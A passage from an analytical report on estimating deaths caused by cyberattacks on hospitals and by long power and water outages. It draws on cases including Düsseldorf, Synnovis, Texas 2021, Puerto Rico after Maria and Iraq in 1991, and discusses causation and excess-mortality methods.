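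The attackers could also have foreseen that the code would leave Ukraine. Prosecutors say they designed it to spread to connected networks, and multinational companies connect their offices to one another. WannaCry, which also spread by itself, had disrupted British hospitals six weeks earlier, so the risk to health care was public knowledge. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, fear of losing control of such code and being harmed by it has led to considerable restraint.

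The attackers may not have foreseen the spread, even if it was foreseeable. Crosignani and colleagues call it inadvertent, and the damage to Rosneft supports them, since Russian officers are unlikely to have wanted to disable their own state oil company. The prosecutors accuse the unit of acting "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties" and say that some of the officers celebrated afterwards. These accounts could both be true, because officers who did not care about harming others may not have tried to predict the harm.

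Predicting which hospitals would lose service was much harder. To foresee the outage at Heritage Valley, a planner would have needed to know that it was connected to the organisation that passed on the code, how that organisation was exposed, and how well both had protected their networks that morning. To foresee the trouble at Sutter, the planner would have needed to know that Sutter depended on Nuance and that Nuance's service would fail without warning its users. Several organisations each held part of this information, and Sutter's own doctors did not know the service would fail this way until their notes went missing.

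The Irregular Warfare Initiative estimates Ukraine's loss from NotPetya at $560 million. If that figure and the $10 billion estimate of total damage are both roughly right, about 94 percent of the economic damage fell outside Ukraine, the intended target. In June 2017 a careful planner could have predicted that the code would cross borders and might well disable some hospitals, but could not have put a defensible number on the people harmed. Forecasting that number without knowing who the victims would be requires a long record of past cases, which cyber operations lack. Even for financial losses, the average is a poor guide to the next event, because by The Loop's figures two events account for more than two-fifths of all losses in 25 years. Lawyers disagree about whether the inability to direct such code at a particular target makes releasing it unlawful.

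Stuxnet's makers could expect limited physical damage without knowing where the code would spread, provided that the conditions restricting its destructive code worked as intended. Larsson (2025), in *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*, calls the civilian impact of Stuxnet's spread considerable, but those conditions left most of the computers it reached working, even if their owners had to pay to have them cleaned. NotPetya had no comparable limit, so any error in predicting how far it would spread also made the forecast of its harm wrong.

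## Have cyberattacks on hospitals killed patients?

Nobody has published a follow-up of the patients whose operations and prescriptions NotPetya disrupted. Three years after the attack, German prosecutors investigated a death that followed a cyberattack on a hospital, but dropped the case because they could not show that the attack had caused it. No court appears to have ruled since then that a cyberattack killed a patient. A London hospital group has said that an attack contributed to one death. Economists who studied attacks on 163 American hospitals estimate that dozens of patients died because of them, but cannot identify which patients.

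### The diverted ambulance in Düsseldorf

On 10 September 2020 the university hospital in Düsseldorf discovered ransomware that had encrypted 30 of its servers. The hospital lost the systems that coordinated staff, beds and treatment, cancelled hundreds of operations and stopped admitting emergency patients. The following night an ambulance crew was bringing in a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery that is often fatal if it bursts. The crew had to take her to Wuppertal instead, 32 kilometres away according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Her treatment began about an hour late, and she died that night.

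The attackers had probably hit the hospital by mistake. They had addressed their note to Heinrich Heine University, to which the hospital belongs, and when the police told them that they were endangering patients, they handed over the key without asking for money. Decrypting the data still took time, and the emergency department did not reopen until 23 September. In a written reply to two members of the state parliament, *Auf neuem Höchststand* (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2020), the state government explained that many criminals release malicious software without choosing targets, to infect as many computers as they can. An attacker who does not know that a network belongs to a hospital cannot estimate the harm to its patients.

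Prosecutors in Cologne opened an inquiry into negligent homicide. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Patient dies after German hospital IT systems were hacked*, they would have to show that the woman would probably have survived if the hospital had not been under attack. *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (Teichmann, 2025), an article on the law and ethics of hospital attacks, gives the legal test in more detail. Someone must have breached a duty of care despite a foreseeable risk, the breach must have affected the outcome, and the death must result from the particular danger that the breach created. Hospital managers who neglect security can also meet this test, and the prosecutors considered for a time whether the Düsseldorf hospital shared the blame. But the case depended on whether the one-hour delay in the woman's treatment had made a difference.

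Prosecutors closed the homicide inquiry in November, after about two months. Christoph Hebbecker of the Cologne prosecutor's office told TechTarget that investigators had been unable to establish a causal link (*Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*). The chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, went further, telling Wired that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" and that the patient's illness was the only cause of death (quoted in Pressman 2020, *Fact check*). CCDCOE reports the conclusion that she "likely would have died anyway".

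Hartmann's statement rules out any effect of the attack. If the patient would probably have died anyway, the delay may still have taken away a small chance of survival. Hebbecker's statement means only that the evidence was insufficient. Teichmann likewise explains the decision by saying that prosecutors could not prove causation with the certainty the law requires.

A small lost chance is nearly impossible to prove in an individual case. Imagine 100 patients with a condition so serious that 80 of them die even with immediate treatment, and suppose that 90 die if treatment starts an hour late. (The figures are invented.) The delay has killed ten people. Yet a doctor asked about any one of the 90 would have to answer that the patient would probably have died anyway, and a prosecutor would have to drop all 90 cases. If a delay raises the risk of death from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and never saves anyone,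 the share of the deaths that it caused is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

which in this example is 10/90, or one in nine. The share exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk. A civil court that asks whether the delay "more likely than not" caused a death could therefore say yes on such statistics only if the risk had more than doubled.

Criminal courts require much stronger proof of what caused a death. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had failed to get help for a dying woman. An expert had put her chance of survival with medical help at 90 percent, and the court held that the remaining 10 percent left reasonable doubt.

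The Düsseldorf inquiry was also narrow. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone else had suffered medical complications during the outage, the chief prosecutor reported that he knew of none that would have justified widening the investigation. His answer applied the threshold for a criminal case, so it doesn't show what happened to the hundreds of people whose operations the hospital cancelled. The state government said it kept no specific statistics on attacks on the health sector.

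### Why people still call it the first death by ransomware

In the first days, the state justice ministry suggested that the woman had died because of the delay, according to DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020). Schneier (2020), a well-known security expert, wrote in *Documented Death from a Ransomware Attack* that he thought it was the first documented case of a cyberattack causing a fatality. The correction came two months later and reached far fewer people. Pressman noticed that Microsoft cited the death in a blog post that same week. CyberScoop's *European raid targeted notorious ransomware gang DoppelPaymer* (2023) still described it as "believed to be the first death directly caused by ransomware". Cluley (2026), in *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*, described the diversion and the hour's delay but left out the prosecutors' finding.

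Part of the reason may be that the early reports were nearly all true. There was an attack, the hospital turned the ambulance away, treatment started late and the woman died. Only the causal claim was wrong or unproven, and no reporter could have checked it in September. The story is also useful to anyone who wants hospitals to spend more on security, although the argument for that spending does not depend on this one case.

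Health officials have publicly acknowledged only one death to which a cyberattack contributed, in London, so a forecaster who compiles cases from press reports and mistakenly includes Düsseldorf will double the count.

### A slow blood test in London

On 3 June 2024 the Russian criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. As with Nuance in 2017, the attackers disabled a supplier rather than the hospitals' own computers. Test results arrived late or not at all. Laboratories could no longer match donated blood to patients, so doctors used type O, which almost anyone can receive, and supplies ran critically short. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

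The hospitals then looked systematically for harm, which nobody had done after NotPetya. The review covered three hospital groups, family doctors in six boroughs and two mental health services, according to a report carried by the charity Patient Safety Learning. By January 2025 doctors had recorded two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and 120 of minor harm, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). These counts are small next to the nearly 12,000 postponements, but they include only harm that a doctor noticed and linked to the attack. They may not yet include slower harm, such as a tumour that grew during a three-month wait.

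In June 2025 King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, one of the three groups, announced that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*). The trust has not disclosed the patient's condition, the length of the wait or the other factors.

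Hospitals in England investigate such deaths to learn what went wrong and prevent a repetition, whereas the prosecutors in Cologne had to decide whether anyone was legally responsible. The English investigators can list a slow test as a contributing factor without establishing that the patient would have lived if the result had come quickly. The London death seems to fit the National Academies' category of partially attributable deaths. The two results do not show that the London attack was deadlier, because investigators using the London approach might well have listed the diversion in Düsseldorf as a contributing factor too, and prosecutors using the German test might have dropped the London case.

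A court may yet have to consider the London death. In May 2026 Japanese police arrested a 28-year-old Russian in Osaka at Germany's request (Greig, 2026, *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*). Germany wanted him over an attack on a German company, but its detectives are now also looking into possible links to Synnovis. British police have their own inquiry and are considering a charge of unlawful killing, according to reports cited by Cluley. Under English law the attack need not have been the only cause of death, but a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that, without the attack, the patient would not have died when they did.

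Few health services publish data on how cyberattacks harm patients. After a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service in 2021, scores of patients had treatment for cancer and other serious conditions postponed, but health executives said they had no figures on specific harm (Claims Journal).

### A birth in Alabama

The case with the clearest mechanism began in July 2019, when ransomware disabled systems at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, and staff could not follow fetal heart monitors on their usual screens. A baby was born with the umbilical cord around her neck and severe brain damage, and died nine months later. Her mother sued, alleging that the monitor had recorded the baby's distress but that the doctors had not seen the results because of the attack. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the obstetrician had texted that she would have delivered the baby by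 caesarean section had she seen the readings. The hospital denied wrongdoing and later settled, so no court decided what had caused the death.

An obstetrician who sees a baby in distress can often prevent injury within minutes, while doctors can do much less for an elderly woman with a failing aorta. Suppose a treatable emergency kills 1 percent of patients who get prompt care and 20 percent of those who do not. By the formula above, the lack of prompt care caused 19 of every 20 deaths in the second group, so a court could reasonably attribute any one of them to it. Deaths are therefore easiest to attribute to delayed care when the patient would probably have survived with prompt care. Very sick patients may make up most of the victims, but they hardly appear in a record built from individual cases.

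### Deaths at 163 American hospitals

Researchers can use statistics to detect deaths from cyberattacks even when they can't prove that an attack killed any particular patient. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the largest study so far, found that Medicare patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were 34 to 38 percent more likely to die there than they would otherwise have been. Medicare is the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities.

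The result could have been different. American hospitals give a good deal of treatment that does not improve health, so a hospital forced to do less might not harm anyone. A working paper of the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites research which found that patients received less intensive treatment while senior heart specialists were away at conferences, and were no more likely to die.

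The economists compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021 from a security company's data, legally required breach reports and news coverage. Of these attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. They then linked the list to Medicare's payment records, which show who entered hospital, when, and whether they left alive. For each attack, they compared the change in outcomes at the affected hospitals with the change over the same weeks at other hospitals in the same state, much as Crosignani and colleagues had compared firms after NotPetya. They excluded the nearest hospitals from the comparison group because those hospitals were receiving diverted patients and so were affected too.

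Such a comparison would mislead if criminals tended to attack hospitals that were already getting worse. The attacked hospitals were busier and less often rural than the rest, but McGlave and colleagues found no characteristic that consistently predicted when an attack would come. Death rates at the attacked hospitals also did not differ from those at other hospitals in the weeks before an attack, so the timing was close to random.

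In the first week of an attack, the number of patients in emergency, inpatient and outpatient care fell by 17 to 25 percent. This complicates any study of deaths, because the patients who still come may differ from the usual ones. Ambulances take the most urgent cases elsewhere, and the share of patients admitted for heart attacks, strokes and similar emergencies fell. Studying only patients admitted before the attack avoids this problem, but it leaves out people the hospital turned away, such as the woman in Düsseldorf.

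The working paper puts the toll at 42 to 67 deaths over the six years. Normally about 3 in every 100 of these patients died in hospital, and during an attack about 4 did. A rise of 34 to 38 percent on a base of 3 is a little over one extra death per 100 patients:

extra deaths ≈ number of patients × (0.04 − 0.03)

At that rate, 42 to 67 deaths correspond to about 4,200 to 6,700 patients. Across 163 hospitals, that is an average of roughly 26 to 41 Medicare patients per hospital when its attack began.

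The same arithmetic shows why nobody noticed these deaths at the time. A hospital with 30 such patients would expect about one death among them without an attack and 1.2 with one, a difference too small for any doctor or coroner to notice. Across 5,000 patients, the expected number is 150 without attacks and 200 with them. Chance alone would usually change the first figure by no more than about 25, so an increase of 50 is detectable. Individual patient files still wouldn't reveal which deaths the attacks caused. If a quarter of the 200 patients died because of the attacks, any given one of them would probably have died anyway.

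Two further results support the view that the attacks caused the increase in mortality. The increase was largest in the most severe attacks, as expected if the disruption was killing people. It was also larger among Black patients, and earlier studies had found that when hospitals are overloaded, care worsens more for Black patients than for white patients.

The estimate rests on perhaps 50 extra deaths, so a few dozen more or fewer would change it a great deal. Hospitals do not always disclose attacks, so the database may be missing some. Most of the attacks came late in the period, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when death rates were changing quickly. Comparing hospitals within the same state reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a virus can hit one city weeks before another. Deaths in hospital are also an imperfect measure, because if staff working on paper take longer to send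 patients home, some who would have died at home die in a ward instead.

The total probably undercounts deaths because it covers only the group in which the economists could measure the effect most reliably. It omits younger patients with other insurance, older people in private Medicare plans, everyone admitted after the attack began, and anyone who died later because of a postponed diagnosis.

Recovery from an attack may also harm patients. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann reported in 2019 that the 30-day death rate after a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points at American hospitals in the three years after a data breach. They suspected that new security measures had slowed doctors down. Their data included lost laptops and other breaches that never interrupted care, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of an attack itself. If they are right, a forecast that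 counts deaths only until the computers are restored will miss some.

### The hospitals next door

When a hospital turns ambulances away, nearby hospitals have to treat the patients. McGlave and colleagues found that the total number of patients in a local area hardly fell during an attack, which implies that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients. They found no evidence of more deaths among patients admitted to those nearby hospitals.

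In May 2021, ransomware disrupted Scripps Health, which runs several hospitals in San Diego, for about a month. Dameff and colleagues (2023) found signs of serious harm at two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Between the four weeks before the attack and the four weeks after it began, ambulance arrivals there rose from 1,741 to 2,354, the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes, which need fast treatment, rose from 22 to 47.

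A second study of the same attack, by Pham and colleagues (2024), found that cardiac arrests at the two hospitals rose from 21 in the four weeks before the attack to 38 during it. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent, then returned to about 41 percent afterwards.

The fall from 40 to 4.5 percent is based on very few patients. There were 38 cardiac arrests in all, so 4.5 percent must mean one survivor out of 22, and 40 percent at most eight out of 20. The drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but worse care is only one possible explanation. During the attack these hospitals received patients whom ambulances would normally have taken to Scripps, possibly after longer journeys and in a worse state. If so, the attack may still have harmed them, but through the extra distance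 rather than crowding at the neighbouring hospitals. Or the additional patients may have had so little chance of survival that they would have died at Scripps in an ordinary month.

The national and San Diego results are compatible. The national study averages many attacks, some of which caused little or no disruption, and counts all Medicare patients, most of whom did not need treatment within minutes. In San Diego, one of the city's largest providers lost its systems for weeks, and the researchers, who worked in the overwhelmed hospitals, measured the emergencies most sensitive to delay. Doctors are more likely to write up an attack on a nearby hospital if it overwhelms their own, so the published case studies probably show worse effects than a typical attack has.

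### No measurable rise in deaths after WannaCry

British evidence from the WannaCry attack in May 2017 seems to contradict the American findings. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and operations within a few days, and emergency departments in five areas temporarily could not accept patients, so ambulances had to drive further (Teichmann). In 2019 Ghafur and colleagues compared English hospital records from that week with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day than normal, but deaths did not rise.

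That result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The researchers counted deaths in emergency departments, where people spend a few hours, while the American increase was among patients already on the wards. Ghafur and colleagues called mortality a crude measure of harm. WannaCry was also milder. A security researcher found a way to stop it the day it spread, and admissions fell 6 percent, compared with 17 to 25 percent in the first week of the American attacks. If deaths rise with the severity of the disruption, as they did in the American data, WannaCry would be expected to cause fewer deaths per patient, and the increase over a single week could easily be too small to detect.

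Total activity across all English hospitals, infected and uninfected, was about normal that week. In England, as in the United States, hospitals that were still working seem to have treated many of the patients that disrupted hospitals could not.

### What a forecaster can use

These studies support a rough forecast of what happens if ransomware hits a typical American hospital. The hospital will probably treat about a fifth fewer patients in the first week, mostly because patients go to neighbouring hospitals, and about one more in every hundred of its older inpatients will die than would have otherwise. Among 200 older inpatients, a forecaster would expect eight to die in hospital instead of six. Chance variation could easily hide a difference of two deaths, so the forecast could be tested only across many attacks.

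Attacks also vary widely around the average. Some disable all of a hospital's systems for a month and others cause little disruption, and planners and emergency managers cannot know beforehand which kind they will face. The 74 attacks led to an average of fewer than one extra death each among the patients studied, but as with power cuts, a few severe cases may account for most of the deaths.

No comparable study covers an attack on a shared supplier such as Synnovis, where dozens of hospitals and GP surgeries lose the same service at once. The American results come from elderly patients in a rich country with many hospital beds nearby, so they would be a poor guide to the effects in a town whose only hospital is already short of staff because of a war.

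Forecasts based on these data are most likely to underestimate deaths from simultaneous attacks on many hospitals. Only about 4 percent of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years studied, so there was nearly always a working hospital near the one attacked. Patients whom Scripps could not treat could go elsewhere, even if they waited longer. If attackers disabled most of a region's hospitals in one night, ambulances would have nowhere to take the sickest patients, and the extra deaths could rise much faster than the number of hospitals hit. The data end in 2021, before attackers had AI agents that could run many intrusions in parallel. The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 suggest that striking a hundred small targets in a month is now feasible.

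Ransomware also leaves a hospital's electricity and water running. Every hospital in these studies could fall back on paper records, telephones and working equipment. A hospital that loses its electricity or water loses much of that fallback too, and its patients go home to houses without power.

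## How many people die when power or water fails for longer?

Death rates rose in most of the long power cuts described here, usually by far more than officials recognised at the time. Storms, a freeze, a grid failure and bombing caused these cuts, which lasted from about ten hours to several months. None resulted from a cyberattack, but forecasters can still use them as evidence of what happens to people once the power is gone.

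### A day or less: New York and the Iberian Peninsula

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, in a blackout that cut off 55 million people in the United States and Canada. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The city attributed six deaths to the blackout, most from carbon monoxide poisoning, Fox News later reported.

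Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, estimated that the blackout killed about 90 people. They fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trend, with a separate term for excess deaths on the blackout days. Deaths rose 28 percent overall. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but accidents normally cause so few deaths that this added only 12. Of the other excess deaths, 38 were from heart and circulatory disease, 3 from respiratory disease and 37 from other illnesses.

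Mortality stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. If some of the 90 would have died within days anyway, deaths should instead have fallen below normal soon afterwards.

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal and stayed off for about ten hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' page on the final expert report, lists oscillations and gaps in voltage control among many interacting causes. News reports linked seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the outage, though some counts were higher.

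García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's daily mortality monitor, which collects death notices from more than 4,000 civil registries and models how many deaths to expect. For the three days from 28 to 30 April, their calculation was

3,630 observed deaths − 3,483 expected deaths = 147 excess deaths

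or 4.2 percent more than expected. On the day of the blackout itself, about 20 fewer people died than the model predicted. The excess came on the next two days, with 84 and 83 extra deaths.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from −35 to 330, so it is consistent with the blackout having killed nobody. García-García and colleagues also calculated a three-day excess for each of 162 spring days in six years, and 11 of those days had a larger excess than 28 April. The interval may be too wide, because its limits match the sums of the three daily limits. That would be appropriate if the model's errors were in the same direction every day. If the daily errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 40 to 250.

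Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, built three models from daily deaths since 2010 and chose the one that best predicted deaths in the weeks of 2025 before the blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days (interval 28 to 300) and 6 in Portugal (interval −65 to 73).

The two studies estimate fairly similar totals for Spain but differ on who died. García-García and colleagues found most of the excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it mainly among women aged 85 and over. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate fell to 72 excess deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, though a longer window also adds noise from days with little connection to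 the blackout.

The outage also interrupted the registries' reports for a few days, so an emergency manager who relied on the mortality monitor would have had no current figures when they were most useful.

### Four days in the cold: Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants in Texas, and the grid operator cut supply to millions of homes to prevent a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Pipes froze and burst, and 14 million people received notices to boil their water.

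The state's final count was 246 deaths, which officials identified from death certificates, surveillance forms and checks on informal reports (Svitek, 2022). Of these people, 161 died of hypothermia, 25 of existing illnesses that worsened (for example because dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped), 22 on icy roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and 9 in falls and similar accidents (Insurance Journal, 2022).

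BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with an interval from 426 to 978. Its reporters projected the trend and seasonal pattern in weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 forward to 2021, then subtracted the result from recorded deaths, excluding those due to Covid-19. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, but the state's list, like most counts of individual deaths, includes few of that kind.

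The storm also hit neighbouring states, which had no widespread outages. Deaths there did not jump, according to a report on the analysis by HPPR, a public radio station. This is good evidence that the loss of power, and not the cold alone, caused much of the rise in excess deaths in Texas. The comparison is imperfect because the cold was not equally severe or unusual in every state.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 of which had reported losing power or water. Death rates fell that spring as Covid-19 vaccines arrived, but they fell less in the homes with outages. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week, compared with a normal weekly death rate of about half a percent.

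In homes that lost both power and water, the difference was 0.60 points, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.16. Downer and colleagues found no significant difference for homes that lost only one. The homes did not report how long their outages lasted, and the main comparison left out the week of the storm and the week after it, so it missed immediate deaths. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha and colleagues, 2021) covered the first days after Hurricane Irma in 2017. In Florida nursing homes that lost power, residents' odds of dying within a week were about 24 percent higher than in homes that kept it.

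### Three months: Puerto Rico

Households in Puerto Rico went without electricity for an average of 84 of the 102 days between Hurricane Maria's landfall and the end of 2017, and without running water for 68, according to the household survey in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018). The survey also produced an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths. The government's count was 64 until August 2018, when it adopted a figure of 2,975 from a study it had commissioned from George Washington University (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

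| Outage | Time without power | Deaths counted individually | Estimated excess deaths | How researchers estimated the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | about 10 hours | 7 | 147 or 167 in three days | daily deaths compared with a model |
| Portugal, 2025 | about 10 hours | 1 | no clear excess | daily deaths compared with a model |
| New York City, 2003 | about a day | 6 | about 90 | daily deaths over 19 years, with a term for the blackout |
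| Texas, 2021 | up to 4 days | 246 | 702 in one week | weekly deaths compared with the 2015–19 pattern |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average by the end of the year | 64 | 910 to 4,645 | death records, or a household survey |

Excess deaths were about 3 times the number of deaths counted individually in Texas, 15 times in New York and more than 20 times in Spain, so multiplying an official toll by a fixed number won't give the total. The ratio depends largely on how thoroughly officials searched for deaths. Texas searched its records for months. In Puerto Rico the toll included only deaths whose paperwork named the hurricane, as *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains, and the forensic institute had to confirm each one.

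### Why estimates of one event differ several-fold

Chance accounts for much of the difference between Kishore's estimate for Puerto Rico and those based on death records. The households in the survey had 9,522 members, of whom 38 died after the hurricane. At the 2016 death rate, about 23 or 24 would have died, so the estimate of 4,645 excess deaths is extrapolated from about 14 or 15 additional deaths in the sample. Chance alone can move a count of 38 by about 12 in either direction, a problem that estimates from complete death records do not have.

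The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, used records from 2010 to 2016 to predict deaths in each month of 2017. In September and October, they found 910 more deaths than predicted, with an interval from 440 to 1,390. They also checked the months before the hurricane, when a sound model should find no excess. The method found none of comparable size, although deaths in January were unusually high.

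Studies that used death records disagree most about the expected number of deaths, which is the normal death rate multiplied by the number of people at risk. That population shrank because many people left Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The George Washington study, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, 2018), estimated excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with and without accounting for these departures. The estimate was 1,191 when the departures were ignored and 2,975 when they were included. Both calculations used the same observed deaths, so the difference of almost 1,800 comes entirely from the expected number.

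Allowing for migration makes sense, because people who have left Puerto Rico no longer add to the deaths expected there. The George Washington team estimated, in a text reprinted by Latino Rebels, that the population fell from about 3.33 million to 3.05 million in five months. But in Kishore's survey, the median age of people who had left and not returned, or were missing, was 25. Young people rarely die, so their departure lowers expected deaths much less than if the same number of pensioners had left.

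Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) used the simplest method in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. They took the 18,510 deaths recorded after the hurricane and subtracted the 16,860 from the same months a year earlier, which left 1,650 excess deaths. This doesn't adjust for the smaller population or for the possibility that the year before was unusual.

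Deaths did not rise in proportion to the time people spent without power. Spagat and van Weezel found much weaker evidence of excess deaths in November and December, when many homes still had no electricity. Perhaps the frailest people had already died or left, and the rest had found ways to cope. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, who accounted for migration, found that the danger lasted until February for older men and for people in the poorest municipalities.

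### What people die of

Carbon monoxide poisons people in nearly all these outages because they run generators or burn fuel indoors. In Spain the gas killed a couple aged 81 and 77 and their 56-year-old son, who had been running a generator indoors to power medical equipment, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026). Fires are another common cause of death. In Madrid, a woman died in a fire started by a candle.

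People who depend on electrical medical equipment at home can die within hours of losing power. A 77-year-old woman in Portugal died when her ventilator's battery ran out before help came. In New York, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, though many of these devices are not needed every hour. After Hurricane Maria, 9.5 percent of the households in Kishore's survey reported a problem with respiratory equipment that needed electricity, and 14.4 percent could not get medicines.

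Illness causes more of these deaths than accidents do. Anderson suggested that in New York this was because pharmacies and food shops closed, ambulances took longer and home medical equipment stopped working. Lifts also stopped, and many high-rise flats had no running water. Her study could not separate these effects. In Puerto Rico, relatives blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the deaths. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from sepsis rose by 43 percent, from Alzheimer's disease by 23 percent and from cardiovascular disease by 18 percent. Cancer deaths did not rise, although six months may be too short to detect the effect of missed diagnoses.

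### A forecast put to the test: Iraq in 1991

In January and February 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations. By the end of the war the country was generating about 4 percent of its prewar electricity output, and water treatment and sewage pumping had largely stopped. Starting in late April, the Harvard Study Team, a group of health specialists and lawyers, spent a little over a week visiting hospitals, clinics, power plants and waterworks. They reported epidemics of waterborne disease and widespread malnutrition. They projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the crisis, and called this figure conservative.

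This was a conditional forecast, made by people who had seen the damage. It is probably the best historical test of whether experts can predict deaths from attacks on a grid, because a larger group, including several of the same researchers, went back to check. In August and September 1991 they interviewed mothers across Iraq about 16,076 children. In 1992 Ascherio and colleagues reported that the death rate among children under five had been 3.2 times as high from January to August 1991 as in the preceding years, and estimated more than 46,900 extra deaths.

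The two figures cover different periods, but per month the projection implies about 14,000 additional child deaths and the survey about 5,900. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of more than two, unless mortality rose steeply after the interviews. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated in 1993 that the war's effects on health killed 111,000 Iraqis of all ages in 1991, also well below the projection for small children alone.

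The survey also suggests that the loss of power was only part of the cause. Child mortality rose about fivefold in the north but by only 70 percent in Baghdad, which depended heavily on electricity. Hundreds of thousands of Kurds had fled into the northern mountains that spring after the government crushed an uprising, and the whole country was under trade sanctions. Neither the projection nor the survey shows how many of the children would have lived if the power stations had stayed intact.

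A longer dispute concerns whether Iraqi mortality figures can be trusted at all. In 1999 UNICEF and the Iraqi government published a survey in which child mortality in the centre and south of the country had more than doubled, from 56 deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. John Blacker and colleagues used those data in 2003 to estimate 400,000 to 500,000 excess deaths of children under five from 1991 to 1998. New surveys after the fall of Saddam Hussein, in which women reported on the same years, found a rate of about 40 deaths per 1,000 births.

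Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 survey to discredit the sanctions, and that there had been no major rise in child mortality after 1990. Surveys that ask about deaths many years earlier also miss some children, because their mothers have died or emigrated, and mothers may leave out a baby who lived only a few days. But several later surveys gave similar results, and these errors would have to be very large to hide a rate of 131.

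If the later surveys are right, they also count against the Harvard projection. Iraq had roughly 650,000 births a year, so 170,000 extra deaths in one year would have raised the five-year average for child mortality by about 50 per 1,000 births, roughly doubling it. The surveys would probably have detected that. The 46,900 deaths in Ascherio's estimate would have raised the average by only about 14 per 1,000 and would have been easier to miss. Interviewers from outside Iraq collected Ascherio's data, which makes official interference less likely than in 1999.

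The Harvard team was right that diarrhoeal disease would spread when clean water ran out, but its estimate was probably too high because it projected a full year from a few days of observations soon after the war. Engineers then restored some of the power supply with parts from wrecked plants, and the government distributed food rations. Predicting those responses was a different task from predicting how dirty water would affect children.

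### Missiles and drones against Ukraine's grid

Russia began a sustained campaign of missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's energy system in October 2022. By late November, the UN human rights office had counted at least 77 civilians killed and 272 injured in the strikes. Most were killed or injured by the weapons themselves, and the count excludes anyone who died later because their home was cold or a medical device had stopped working.

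In 2024 the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine examined nine waves of strikes between March and August. They visited seven damaged or destroyed power plants and 28 affected communities. Power cuts had interrupted water supply, sewage treatment, heating, health care and schooling. Older people and people with disabilities suffered most, especially in tall buildings where the lifts had stopped. The monitors reported that experts expected outages of 4 to 18 hours a day in the coming winter, but this forecast did not include deaths.

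The monitors did not estimate excess deaths. The difficulty Santos-Burgoa and colleagues had with Puerto Rico's population would be far worse in Ukraine, where millions of people have left and others live under occupation. Spagat and van Weezel argue that estimates for wars will probably be no better than those for Maria, which had good death records and a simple counterfactual.

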